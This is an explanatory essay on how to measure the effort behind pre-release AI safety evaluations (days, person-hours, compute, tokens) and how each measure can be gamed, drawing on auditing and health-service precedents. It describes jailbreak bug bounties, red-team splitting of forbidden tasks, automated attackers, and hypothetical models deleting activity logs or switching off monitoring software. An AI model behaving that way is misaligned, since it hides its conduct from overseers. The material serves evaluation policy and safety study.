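# Measuring the effort behind AI safety evaluations: alternatives to counting days, and how each can be gamed

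## What evaluation effort is, why days measure it poorly, and how measures get gamed

A pre-release safety evaluation is a set of tests that an AI developer, or an outside group working with it, runs on a new model before it goes into use. Some tests measure what the model can do, such as whether it could guide an untrained person through making a pathogen or break into a company's network without help. Others examine how the model behaves, such as whether it lies about its work or switches off the software that monitors it. Developers use the results to decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with which safeguards, and they usually publish a summary.

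Evaluation effort is the labour, computing and expertise that people spend on finding out what a model can or will do. A test result means little to someone who does not know how much effort went into it. Outsiders can seldom see that effort, but they can see how many days the testing took, so they have mostly judged it by its length.

The simplest test is a list of questions with known answers. In much current testing, evaluators give the model a computer, some tools and a goal, and leave it to work, sometimes for hours. One complete run of a model or agent on one task is called a rollout. Models do not behave the same way every time, so evaluators repeat a task over many rollouts. In red teaming, people or programs try to make the model fail or cause harm, much as hackers hired by a company attack its systems.

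Success in such tests is stronger evidence than failure. If a model breaks into a practice network, the evaluators know that it can, but if it fails, they know only that it failed with the prompts, tools and time they gave it. It might have succeeded with a better prompt, a working search tool, some extra training on similar tasks (fine-tuning), or a larger allowance of text to read and write. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability by such means. How far readers can trust a report that a model lacks some dangerous ability therefore depends largely on how much elicitation the evaluators did.

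The same holds for behaviour. Suppose a model deletes its activity logs in one of every thousand rollouts. Evaluators who watch 200 rollouts have about an 18 percent chance (1 − 0.999^200) of seeing it happen at least once, and those who watch 3,000 have a 95 percent chance. The team that stopped at 200 will most likely write, truthfully, that it saw no such behaviour.

### Why people count days

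Days have three advantages over anything else an outsider might count. They are public, since a developer announces its release date and often when outside testers got access. They are simple, since a journalist can subtract one date from the other. They are also hard to dispute, whereas readers can question a claim of 4,000 hours of expert labour by asking who counted as an expert and what counted as labour.

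Standards have adopted the same unit. The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a collection of published testing periods, calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 evaluation standard, gives the same figure for substantially novel systems. Developers' own statements can be vaguer. Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 Pro said outside testers had access for "a number of weeks".

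Even a count of days needs a start and an end, and these can be hard to pin down. The longest well-documented period in that collection was for GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, received access four weeks earlier, on 10 July. It worked actively for three weeks and shared preliminary results on 1 August. It is unclear whether METR still had access in the last days before the release. The same evaluation therefore comes to 20 working days if counted from access to release, which would just meet the Code's figure, but only about 15 if counted by active work.

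The end point raises a larger difficulty, because a developer's own staff may use a model long before the public does. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that internal use can already pose unacceptable risks of misuse or misalignment, and that even storing a powerful model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) exposes them to theft. Testing before public release comes too late for those risks, however many days it lasts. *Beware delaying public deployment* makes a similar argument against withholding a model from the public while development and internal use continue. One of its examples is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had been withholding from public release for four months at the time. On its own, that figure shows how long the public waited, but not what testers did in the meantime or how the company's staff used the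 model, so it would be misleading in a table of testing periods.

### The waiting periods proposed in November 2026

Partly for this reason, the newest proposals start the clock before internal use. The best known comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a federal law based on five principles, one of which is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. The limit would be a waiting period "set at perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). A qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. During the wait, a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to make later models more capable.

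Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment, and *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the period may grow longer. Work on safety and security is exempt, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recommends 60 to 90 days, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) connects the gap with pressure from investors and rivals. Amodei argues that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting immediately on the next generation.

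That defence concerns speed. The wording of the 14-day promise does not oblige Anthropic to test the model during those days, and Amodei's outline of a law treats testing and auditing as a separate principle from the speed limit. The wait serves to slow development at least as much as to give testers time. The motive is plain in his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he wanted capabilities to advance more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up.

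Critics have judged the wait by how much it slows AI development. Days measure this well, and the question can be settled without knowing whether anyone ran any tests. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Häggström, who wants development to stop altogether, reached a similar order of magnitude with a rough calculation, multiplying six more generations of models by 14 days each to get 84 days. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) compares enforced lags of this kind with a cap on the share of computing power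 that goes into capabilities research, and slightly favours the cap.

Anthropic announced another delay in the same essay that is also easy to mistake for testing time. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment. The delay may be worthwhile, but evaluators can't use it to test the next model because that model doesn't exist yet.

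*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a rule that comes much closer to measuring testing. A developer could use a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) only for safety testing until X calendar days after filing its hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights, and it no longer matches if the developer changes them. The auditor can therefore establish afterwards when the waiting period began and whether the model in use is the one on file. X would start at 10 and might rise to 90, on the reasoning that more capable models have problems that are harder to bring out in a short test, such as those involving large groups of agents, very long tasks and memory.

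Much of the proposal is meant to prevent evasion. Developers could keep training a checkpoint during its wait. annawang considered forbidding this but decided against it, partly because a ban would give developers a reason to pull out fewer checkpoints for testing. A developer that claimed a model was too weak to fall under the rule, and later found otherwise, would face a penalty. These provisions make the waiting period hard to tamper with, but the short form of the rule doesn't specify how much testing happens during it.

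Time has some value of its own, whoever is working, but it adds little to what evaluators learn about an unreleased model unless they use it for testing. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), two economists of regulation, distinguish learning about a technology by doing, as people scale it up, from learning by waiting, as time passes with the scale held fixed. A released model offers plenty of learning by waiting, since thousands of users and researchers keep finding things out about it, while an unreleased checkpoint on a locked server offers very little. More time does allow tests that nobody can hurry. For example, a ten-day evaluation can't show what an agent does in its third week of continuous work, no matter how many people watch. A minimum number of days can therefore rule out some inadequate evaluations, but it can't identify a good one.

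### Resources, tests and evidence

Two invented developers, Alder and Birch, illustrate how much evaluation effort can differ over the same ten days. Each files a fingerprint on 1 March and puts its model to internal use on 11 March. At Alder, two engineers spend two working days on the model. They run the tests left over from the previous model, 200 tasks with one rollout each, look over the scores, and do no further work on the model until the 11th. Birch has 24 people working eight hours on each of the ten days. They run 400 tasks with 50 rollouts each, and several of them work only on improving the prompts and tools.

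| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar days | 10 | 10 |
| Person-hours | 32 | 1,920 |
| Rollouts | 200 | 20,000 |

Birch has used 60 times as much labour and run 100 times as many rollouts. Both companies can truthfully state that their model went through a ten-day safety testing period.

Publishing the lower rows of the table instead would not show what the evaluators learned. Suppose a configuration error at Birch left every agent unable to save a file, so all the hacking tasks failed. The totals would still be 1,920 person-hours and 20,000 rollouts, but nobody at Birch would have learned whether the model can hack.

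A measure of evaluation effort can thus track resources, tests, or evidence. Resources are the hours of work, computing, and money that went in. Tests are the tasks the evaluators ran with those resources, how often they ran them, and which threats they tested for. Evidence is how far the results should move a careful reader's opinion of the model. Days do not quite measure even resources, since they only limit the time in which somebody could have spent them.

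Resources are the easiest of these to count and the least informative. A team that automates its work may learn as much as before in half the hours, but a measure of hours will make it appear to have put in less effort. How much effort is needed also depends on what the tests find. If a model breaks into the practice network in the first hour, that hour is enough to establish the danger, whereas a reassuring result needs a great deal of effort behind it.

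People want to know about the evidence an evaluation produces, but it can't be measured directly, so the length of the published report is a tempting substitute. In September 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic's model cards and risk reports already ran to hundreds of pages, but conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) took this as an admission that page count does not measure completeness, which seems right.

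### Goodhart's law in four forms

Developers will take notice of a measure once it appears in headlines, contracts or law, and that turns these modest bookkeeping problems into more serious ones. Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments rely on them for control. Goodhart's law, in its broader current form, is that a measure tends to lose its value as a guide once people are judged by it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, only one of which involves anyone trying to mislead.

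The regressional variant comes from noise. Any measure reflects partly the thing one cares about and partly accident, so choosing the highest scores also selects for accident. Suppose a regulator ranks developers by person-hours of testing and holds up the leader as an example. Some developers log more hours because their tools are slow or their staff fill in time sheets generously. If such accidents account for half of the variation between developers and are unrelated to useful work, a developer that reports 1,000 hours above the average has probably done only about 500 hours more useful work than average. The regulator would then overestimate the leader's useful work, even though no one cheated.

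In the extremal variant, the measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not far outside it. An evaluation with 20 red teamers probably finds more flaws than one with five. A developer that acts on this by recruiting 20,000 members of the public for a weekend is far outside the range where anyone has observed that connection. Most of the recruits will try the same dozen tricks, and the staff will not have time to read their submissions.

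The causal variant is the greatest threat to a rule about days. Suppose developers that test for longer do release safer models. The reason may be that they have large safety teams, which both find more flaws and take more time. Requiring a developer with two evaluators to wait 60 days would not give it a large team, so the rule would lengthen the wait without changing what produced the correlation.

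In the last variant, the adversarial one, someone with other aims knows the measure and acts on that knowledge. If a rule let the clock start from any "sufficiently similar" checkpoint, a developer in a hurry could file the fingerprint of a half-trained model early, and most of the wait would be over by the time the finished model was ready. annawang lists the starting point among the things a legislator must settle, and a separate clock for each exact set of weights prevents this. But a developer that must report rollouts can still cut one long task into 50 short ones. Raising a reported measure without learning more about the model is padding, and it is what people usually mean by gaming. An auditor who looks only for padding will miss the other three variants, because in those every number may be reported honestly.

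### What happens to the work that nobody counts

Padding leaves the rest of the testing unchanged, but a measure can also make the testing worse by drawing people away from work it does not cover. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic account of why this happens. In it, an employer wants two things from a worker but can measure only one. If schools pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, for example, teachers will spend less of the day on curiosity and clear expression, which the tests do not capture. This can happen even when workers are diligent and honest, because their attention is limited and the payment makes one use of it more attractive.

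A simple version of their model shows when this becomes serious. Let task 1 be running rollouts, which a regulator can count, and task 2 be reading the transcripts closely, which it cannot. Write B₁ and B₂ for the value to the regulator of a little more of each. Let C₁₂ stand for how much an extra unit of task 1 raises the cost of doing more of task 2, and C₂₂ for how fast the cost of task 2 rises as the worker does more of it. For every extra unit of running, the worker then gives up C₁₂/C₂₂ units of reading. The reward that the regulator should attach to rollouts is proportional to

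B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂),

and it shrinks further the noisier the count is and the more the worker dislikes risk. Put in some numbers. If a unit of running is worth 1, a unit of reading is worth 3, and each unit of running displaces half a unit of reading, the formula gives 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5. The regulator in that case does better to offer no reward for rollouts at all.

This strong result depends on the tasks competing for the same people. Where one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the conclusion reverses. For example, a reward for building better test environments may also lead to better reading, because the transcripts become clearer. Unmeasured work also doesn't necessarily fall to zero. Holmström and Milgrom allowed for workers who do a certain amount of each task without extra pay, and developers likewise have their own reasons to look for flaws, such as avoiding lawsuits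 and the embarrassment of a public failure. How far a measure drives out uncounted work depends on how strong those reasons are compared with the reward, and they may not be very strong for a company a few weeks behind a competitor.

In the early 2000s the English health service published star ratings for hospitals and ambulance services. The ratings rested largely on a few targets, and managers who missed them could lose their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) found that reported performance improved sharply, but could not establish how much of the improvement was genuine. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of treating them within the four-hour target. Others brought in extra staff while inspectors took the figures.

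The ambulance services also had a target, which was to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. If crews had just driven as fast as they could, a chart of their response times would be smooth around the eight-minute mark. In some services it had a spike just below eight minutes and a sudden drop just after. Inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" times to bring them under eight minutes. The services also disagreed about when the clock started and which calls were life-threatening. Anyone writing a rule about testing periods will face the same two problems in deciding when the period begins and which models it covers.

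Bevan and Hood used two terms from studies of Soviet planning that apply directly to a floor, meaning a minimum value of a measure that a rule requires. One is the threshold effect, in which a target gives those below it a reason to improve and those comfortably above it a reason to let their performance slip to the target. If a developer has been testing for 35 working days and the law sets a floor of 20, the developer can now argue against its own evaluators that 20 days are legally enough.

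A ratchet effect arises when the authority bases next year's target on this year's performance. A manager who does unusually well then gets a harder target, so it is prudent to do no better than necessary. This is hard to detect in the records because withheld effort leaves no trace. A regulator would create this problem by resetting a minimum each year to the industry average, and the most thorough developers would have the most reason to hold back. A minimum that rises on a schedule fixed in advance, such as annawang's possible increase from 10 days to 90, does not have this effect.

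### Three questions for any measure

These mechanisms suggest three questions to put to any proposed measure of evaluation effort.

1. What is the cheapest way to raise it without learning more about the model?
2. Which record would expose someone who had done that?
3. What would a floor do to developers who are already above it?

The easiest way to game a count of days is to file the model's fingerprint and leave the model idle on the server, which takes almost no work. The start and end dates won't reveal this, but the server's log of rollouts will, particularly when read alongside the evaluators' time sheets. At Alder, both show little or no activity after the second day. A ten-day minimum would not have required any more work from Alder, while at Birch it would have given any executive impatient for the model a reason to ask why the next evaluation needed more than two engineers.

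## Counting person-hours

A person-hour is one hour of work by one person. Birch's 24 testers worked 1,920 person-hours and Alder's two engineers worked 32, so this measure shows a difference between the companies that a count of days does not. The data is also fairly easy to collect, since many firms already keep timesheets. But "hours of safety testing" has no settled meaning, so a developer can change the total substantially by choosing whose hours to include, when to start counting and which record to use.

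### Whose hours, from when, and from which record

Evaluation staff design the test tasks, build the environments in which the model attempts them, run the tests, fix what breaks, and grade and interpret the results. Managers oversee all of it. Only some of this work involves using the model, so counting only those hours would leave out the week a biologist takes to write one good task. If the count includes every meeting, it will rise as the company's bureaucracy grows.

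Suppose three engineers at Birch spent two months before 1 March building the 400 tasks, each working 160 hours a month. Those 960 hours would raise Birch's total from 1,920 to 2,880. But if Birch later uses the same tasks for four models in all, only a quarter of the design work belongs to this model, and the total is 2,160. Since all three totals are honest, Birch would do best to report the design hours separately and say how many models share them.

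Choosing a start date raises a similar problem. Developers often test early checkpoints, and they learn something from that work, but about weights they will never release. Those hours, too, are better reported on a separate line than counted in the total or left out.

Timesheets cover thinking and reading as well as typing, but people often fill them in from memory, and a vague category such as "model quality" can conceal almost any kind of work. Access logs show when each request reached the model. They are harder to embellish, but they miss work done away from the model and can't show whether a person was present. Surveys can recover hours that nobody wrote down, but they rely on what people remember and are willing to admit.

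### Reconstructing hours from a log

The most detailed published estimate, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), combines a log with a survey. The team, most of them at Anthropic, had built classifiers, models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. They tested whether outsiders could find a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on nearly every dangerous question in a field. Through HackerOne, a company that runs such contests, they invited 405 people to try ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered a reward of up to $15,000. About 183 people actively participated.

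Anthropic had a log of their queries but no timesheets. The team therefore cut time into buckets of equal length and treated a participant as working throughout any bucket in which that person sent at least one query. The total is then

T = d × N(d),

where d is the length of a bucket and N(d) is the number of active buckets at that length.

The estimate depends heavily on the bucket length d. Suppose a tester sends queries at 10:00, 10:04 and 10:50. The formula gives ten minutes of work with five-minute buckets and an hour with half-hour buckets. The tester may have spent the long gap drafting the next attack or eating lunch, and the log would be the same in either case.

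To choose the bucket length, the team asked participants during the programme how many hours they had worked, and 69 answered. Each received $50 and was told clearly that the payment did not depend on the number of hours. The team chose the bucket length that brought the log-based total for these 69 people closest to the total they had reported, then applied it to everyone. This gave a mean estimate of 4,720 hours (90 percent interval 3,241 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active participant.

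The top of that range is more than twice the bottom. Some of the width comes from fitting a single number to 69 people. The team drew 69 people at random from this group 100,000 times, allowing repeats, and refitted the bucket length each time. This procedure, called a bootstrap, shows how much the estimate depends on who happened to answer.

The rest comes from a check on the method. The team split the respondents 1,000 times into groups of 45 and 24, fitted the bucket length to the 45, and checked whether the resulting interval contained the hours reported by the other 24. To contain them 90 percent of the time, the interval had to stretch from the 0.05th to the 99.95th percentile of the bootstrap results, which in theory should have contained them 99.9 percent of the time. If the results follow a bell curve, this makes the interval about twice as wide. This is probably because no single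 bucket length suits both a tester who sends a query every minute and one who thinks for half an hour between attempts.

Such differences partly cancel out in a large group, so an interval calibrated on groups of 24 may be wider than necessary for 183 people. An error that all the respondents share does not cancel out, and the interval does not account for it. Sharma and colleagues warn that any consistent error in self-reports is probably upwards. People round up, count their breaks and like to seem diligent. If the 69 overstated their hours by a quarter, the mean would drop to roughly 3,800 hours and the bottom of the interval to about 2,600. The paper's headline figure of "over 3,000" hours is a cautious reading of the original interval, but with that correction the total could be below 3,000.

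The team also checked for automated traffic by removing queries that arrived at more than one and a half times the fastest manual rate. The mean changed by less than 150 hours, which is reassuring about fast scripts, but these hardly affect the method anyway because a thousand queries in one bucket count the same as one. A slow script that sent one query per bucket all night would add far more hours and still pass this check.

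Even a perfect count would have measured only the effort against one prototype, not against the classifiers with far fewer refusals that Anthropic built later. The prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, too much for a real product. Some of the hours also went into exploiting the grading instead of attacking the safeguards. The highest-scoring participants mostly reworded dangerous questions as harmless ones or drew out very long answers that happened to contain the right keywords.

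### Recording hours as the work happens

Logging hours at the time is easier than reconstructing them later, and a recent data protection study is a good model of how to report them. European Union rules require Alphabet, Google's parent company, to share anonymised search records with competing search engines. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of six tried to work out who had made the searches. The test ran from 19 October to 9 November 2026, Alphabet paid for it, and Google staff checked the suspected matches. The team received instructions on time tracking before they began, and they logged the time they spent on their own unsuccessful searches.

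They worked for 283 hours and got 93 hits, each of which tied at least one group of search records to the right person. They spent 153 of those hours on attacks that began with a named person, such as a conference speaker, and looked for that person's searches. They spent another 32 on attacks that began with a search record and looked for its author, and 98 on strategy and planning. All the hits came from attacks that began with a person.

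| Hours counted | Hours | Hours per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks beginning with a person | 153 | 1.6 |
| Both kinds of attack | 185 | 2.0 |
| Both kinds of attack, plus planning | 283 | 3.0 |

Leaving out the planning cuts the effort per match by a third, and leaving out the unsuccessful approach as well cuts it almost by half. The paper's abstract gives 3 hours per match, and then 1.6 hours "further excluding planning and strategy efforts", but the 1.6 also omits the 32 hours spent on attacks that produced no confirmed match. Readers can catch this error only because d'Entremont and colleagues published the hours for each part as well as the total.

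Someone who already has the recipe should expect to spend about 1.6 hours per hit when repeating the attack. A newcomer would also have to plan and try things that fail, so 3.0 hours is closer. An AI developer has a reason to quote the larger kind of figure if it wants its safeguards to look hard to break, or the smaller if it wants its testing team to look efficient.

The hours per match also depend on which matches are counted. The paper compares its 3 hours per confirmed match with the 24.2 hours per suspected match in an earlier attempt to re-identify patients in a clinical study report. The search team had 1,972 suspected matches, so it spent less than nine minutes on each by the earlier definition.

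All of these figures leave out some work. The authors acknowledge that the 283 hours exclude the time Google's staff spent on checking. If each of the 1,972 submissions took ten minutes to check, checking alone would have taken 329 hours, more than the whole recorded effort.

If testers don't log their hours, there may be no total to report. The UK's Office for National Statistics had 30 of its staff try to identify people in results from the 2021 census. They fitted the work around their normal duties, and according to d'Entremont and colleagues, nobody could reliably measure the total time. Employees who test a new AI model between other jobs are in much the same position.

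### Hours in the system cards of 2026

A system card is a developer's document describing a new model and how it was tested. The 2026 cards give hours for some of the red teaming, but not in a consistent form.

In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 described a public contest to break the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Participants had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believed to correspond to "on the order of 1,000 hours of effort". That is 36 seconds per attempt. The card does not explain the conversion, and "on the order of" could mean anything from several hundred hours to a few thousand. Participants were also attacking an older model as a stand-in for Fable 5, with similar but not identical safeguards. A private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, for which Anthropic gave no hours.

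According to the same card, the testing company 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on one ransomware task, and another company, Trajectory Labs, needed five days to adapt a single attack to the final safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a way to get answers to single questions within a few hours and extended it to some longer tasks in about two more days. It warned that its time and effort did not measure how robust the safeguards were, and that readers should not compare them with its work on other models. The testing window was short, and the institute had to adapt its methods to a new kind of task. Any such total includes time spent learning how to do the test, which the next evaluation may not need to repeat.

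By September the reported units differed even more. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported roughly 74 hours of work and more than 6,500 requests by Trajectory Labs, or about 41 seconds per request. For 10a Labs it reported only a count of more than 6,700 "automated and manual prompts". At Trajectory Labs' pace, those prompts would take about 76 hours, but if a script sent most of them, people might have worked for only an afternoon. A third company, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker.

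Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks, and a review of the transcripts then established what each had achieved. In ten of them, the testers had split a forbidden task into requests that were each harmless on their own. Only four of those ten sessions produced a working exploit, each time with help from a weaker model. This work is slow and takes skill, but the card does not give the hours spent on it.

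### When agents do the testing

AI agents now do much of the work that person-hours used to measure. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used human experts and outside testers, but it also devoted more than 700,000 GPU-hours to an automatic search for universal jailbreaks. A GPU-hour is an hour of running time on one specialised chip, and this figure uses the Nvidia A100 as the standard. Since 700,000 person-hours would be a year's work for about 350 people, comparing GPU-hours directly with person-hours would be badly misleading. *OpenAI unveils GPT-Red to harden GPT-5.6 against attacks* (Tarre, July 2026) reports on one of the company's attacking models, built as part of a wider effort to automate safety testing. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran new rounds of testing with its latest internal attackers.

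Agents also work differently from people. The automated attacker that Anthropic used on Fable 5 could rewind a conversation and try another route whenever the safeguards blocked it. The people in the bug bounty could not rewind, so an hour of their time produced a weaker attack than it might have if they could.

In the search-data study, total effort per hit fell from more than five hours in the early stages to about three overall as the team automated more of the process. d'Entremont and colleagues don't credit automation with all of this, because the team was also gaining experience and had changed its targets. Some of the work also shifted from the attackers to the checkers. Counting only suspected matches with a clear outcome, the team sent Google about 9 for every hit when a person reviewed them first, and about 19 when nobody did. This roughly doubled the checkers' work per hit, but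 the increase went unrecorded because only the attackers kept a log.

Person-hours leave out the work done by AI agents, so totals can't be reliably compared with those from earlier years. If a developer reports 2,000 hours of red teaming for one model and 500 for its successor, it may have built better tools or tested less thoroughly, and readers can't tell which from the totals. A developer could convert its agents' work into "equivalent" person-hours by estimating how long people would have needed, but it would then be choosing the conversion rate itself.

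Human hours are still worth reporting for the work that people do, which is increasingly reading and judging. For example, reading all of Birch's 20,000 rollouts at five minutes per transcript would take 1,667 hours, which is most of the company's total. If Birch reported 100 hours of reading, an outsider could infer that people had read about 6 percent of the transcripts and that either software or nobody had judged the rest.

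### Ways to pad the count

The easiest way to inflate a count of person-hours is to have people present but doing little. A developer can assign ten employees to watch agents run, or leave a session open overnight. Timesheets alone will not expose this, but comparing them with access logs may. A day of claimed red teaming should produce some traffic to the model, and that traffic should vary as people try new ideas. A script that repeats one prompt every few minutes is easy to spot once someone reads the prompts.

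Unskilled hours are harder to object to, since people really are working. A novice may spend 40 hours failing at something an expert would manage in two, so a developer that reports only total hours gets more credit for hiring the novice. South Korea's accountants faced this problem when they set standard hours for audits. Kim and Lee (2019), in *The Effect of KICPA Audit Proficiency on Discretionary Accruals*, describe two main issues in setting the standard, which were how many hours to require and how to adjust for the proficiency of different ranks of auditor. Reporting hours separately by level of expertise at least shows how much of the total came from experts.

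Relabelling may be the most tempting method, because it needs no extra work. Engineers constantly test a new model for things unrelated to danger, such as whether it writes good code, runs fast enough or annoys customers. A manager can book much of this as safety testing. Debugging is a more genuine borderline case. The configuration error imagined earlier, which stopped every agent at Birch from saving a file, might take 300 hours to track down. Birch would have to do that work before its hacking tests could produce meaningful results, but would learn nothing about the model from it. If timesheets assign hours to particular tests and list repairs separately, an auditor can ask which finding each block of time contributed to.

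A developer can also spend its hours on tests whose results it already knows. Staff who supervise and write up a tenth run of the same easy questions log genuine, documented hours. A list of the distinct tasks, with the hours spent on each and the date each last produced a new result, would make this obvious.

### What happened when auditors' hours became a standard

Financial auditors, who check whether a company's accounts are accurate, have recorded their hours for decades, and they sometimes record too few. An audit firm often agrees its fee in advance, so a junior who needs 120 hours for a job budgeted at 100 may record 100 and work the other 20 unpaid in the evenings. Accountants call this eating time, and it makes the next year's budget too small as well. Salaried AI evaluators working late before a launch could easily under-report in the same way, whereas a legal minimum number of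 hours would encourage them to over-report. Anyone who checks timesheets needs to know which of these incentives applies.

After an accounting scandal at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering in 2015, South Korea's parliament changed the law, and in February 2019 the country's institute of accountants published standard audit hours for 11 groups of companies. Kim and Jeong (2022) studied the results in *The effect of application of standard audit hour on audit quality*. They judged audit quality by discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that rests on managers' judgement and that managers can use to make a year look better. Smaller accruals suggest a stricter audit.

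Discretionary accruals shrank after the standard took effect, and they shrank more where hours had risen more. Senior auditors' share of the hours made no difference to the decline, which is a little surprising. The gain from extra hours was larger where auditors spent more of their time on quarterly or half-yearly reviews. These findings support the standard, though accruals are an indirect sign of quality. The same reform also tightened the checks on listed companies' internal controls, so the extra hours may explain only part of the decline.

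An earlier scheme had less encouraging results. Between 2011 and 2014, the institute published average hours as guidance, without special penalties. A 2017 study cited by Kim and Jeong found that auditors above the average kept cutting their hours every year, while the hours of those below it followed no steady trend. This is the threshold effect again, even though the averages were not binding. The cuts may have done little harm, because extra hours were associated with better accounts only among auditors who had been below the average. The 2019 rules created a different problem, because they did not let a company's standard fall below its actual hours in the previous year. An unusually thorough audit therefore raised the standard for the next one, as in the Soviet ratchet.

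Hours also seem to have become a poorer guide to quality once they were a target. Asia Economy's *Increase in Audit Hours and Fees, Quality Improvement* describes a Korean Accounting Association review of how often auditors made companies correct their accounts. Corrections were more likely in longer audits, but this link weakened after the standard was introduced. Goodhart's law could explain that, but so could diminishing returns. Park's *Hangonghoe Announces Revision of Standard Audit Hours* describes the standard as a minimum. The institute later revised it to take more account of each company's circumstances.

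Publishing hours can change behaviour even when no minimum number is required. South Korea makes audit hours public, and *Increasing Audit Effort through the Public Disclosure of Audit Hours* finds that companies with higher ratings for environmental and social conduct bought more audit hours between 2011 and 2019. The paper suggests that shareholders use audit hours to back up the rating. An AI developer with a reputation for caution might buy testing hours for the same reason, and some of those hours would be useful.

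The United States came close to requiring a broader set of figures. In November 2024, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors, adopted a plan to make audit firms publish data on their work. PrimeGlobal's *Regulatory rollbacks in US auditing* lists the involvement of partners and managers, workload, training hours and staff retention among the data. The plan needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but the board withdrew it before getting that approval. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules* (2025) is dated 11 February 2025, less than three months after the board filed the plan. Bloomberg Government's *US Audit Board Yanks Firm Transparency Rules to Gain SEC Support* (2025) reports that much of the accounting industry had opposed the plan, and that the withdrawal followed talks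 with a commission that had changed under the new administration. The plan stayed on the board's agenda at the time.

The comparison with auditing has limits. A company's accounts look much the same from one year to the next, and there are enough similar companies to estimate how long an audit of a given size should take. But only a few AI developers release frontier models, a few each year, and each model has abilities that the last one lacked. Auditors come from outside the company and face penalties for poor work, while AI developers do most of their own testing and keep their own timesheets. Researchers could compare Korean audit hours with discretionary accruals across many firms, but nobody has an equivalent measure for AI evaluations. Automation adds a further problem, because a Korean-style rule that tied each year's minimum to the previous year's hours would oblige an AI developer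 to keep paying for labour that its agents had already replaced.

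## Counting compute, tokens and agent runs

Once agents do most of the testing, a developer can log what the agents used instead of the hours people worked. The developer can then report how much text the agents read and wrote, how many attempts they made, how long the chips ran, or how much the testing cost.

### Why the units don't convert

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. A token budget is the most tokens a model may read and write in one attempt. The total for an evaluation is the tokens per attempt, times the attempts per task, times the number of tasks. If Birch gave each of its 20,000 rollouts a budget of 2 million tokens, its agents could use up to 40 billion. A developer that gave 40 tasks ten attempts each, at 100 million tokens an attempt, could reach the same total. Even with equal totals, Birch would have the better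 chance of catching a rare misbehaviour, and the other developer would have the better chance of finding out whether the model can carry through a very long attack.

Budgets also differ in what they count. Some count only the text a model writes. Others also count everything it reads, which is usually far more, because an agent rereads its earlier steps before taking the next one. Many evaluators limit turns (steps by the agent) or minutes instead. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), converts such limits to tokens in order to compare them. People usually run SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, with a cap of 50 to 250 turns. The team's own agents had used 473,000 tokens by turn 50 and 16 million by turn 250, so a fivefold difference in turns meant a 34-fold difference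 in tokens.

Chip time is a less direct measure of testing. OpenAI used 700,000 GPU-hours to attack GPT-5.6, but nobody outside the company can convert that into a number of attacks, because the number depends on the size of the attacking model and how efficiently OpenAI ran it.

Dollar costs are hard to compare across evaluations because they depend heavily on the task. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 report on work with the security company Irregular, found that runs capped at 1,000 turns cost from under $1 on easy tasks to nearly $100 on some hard ones. Prices also change, and a developer need not pay the list price to run its own model. METR (2026), reviewing ways to measure ability against spending, says the cost should include the experiments an agent ran as well as its tokens.

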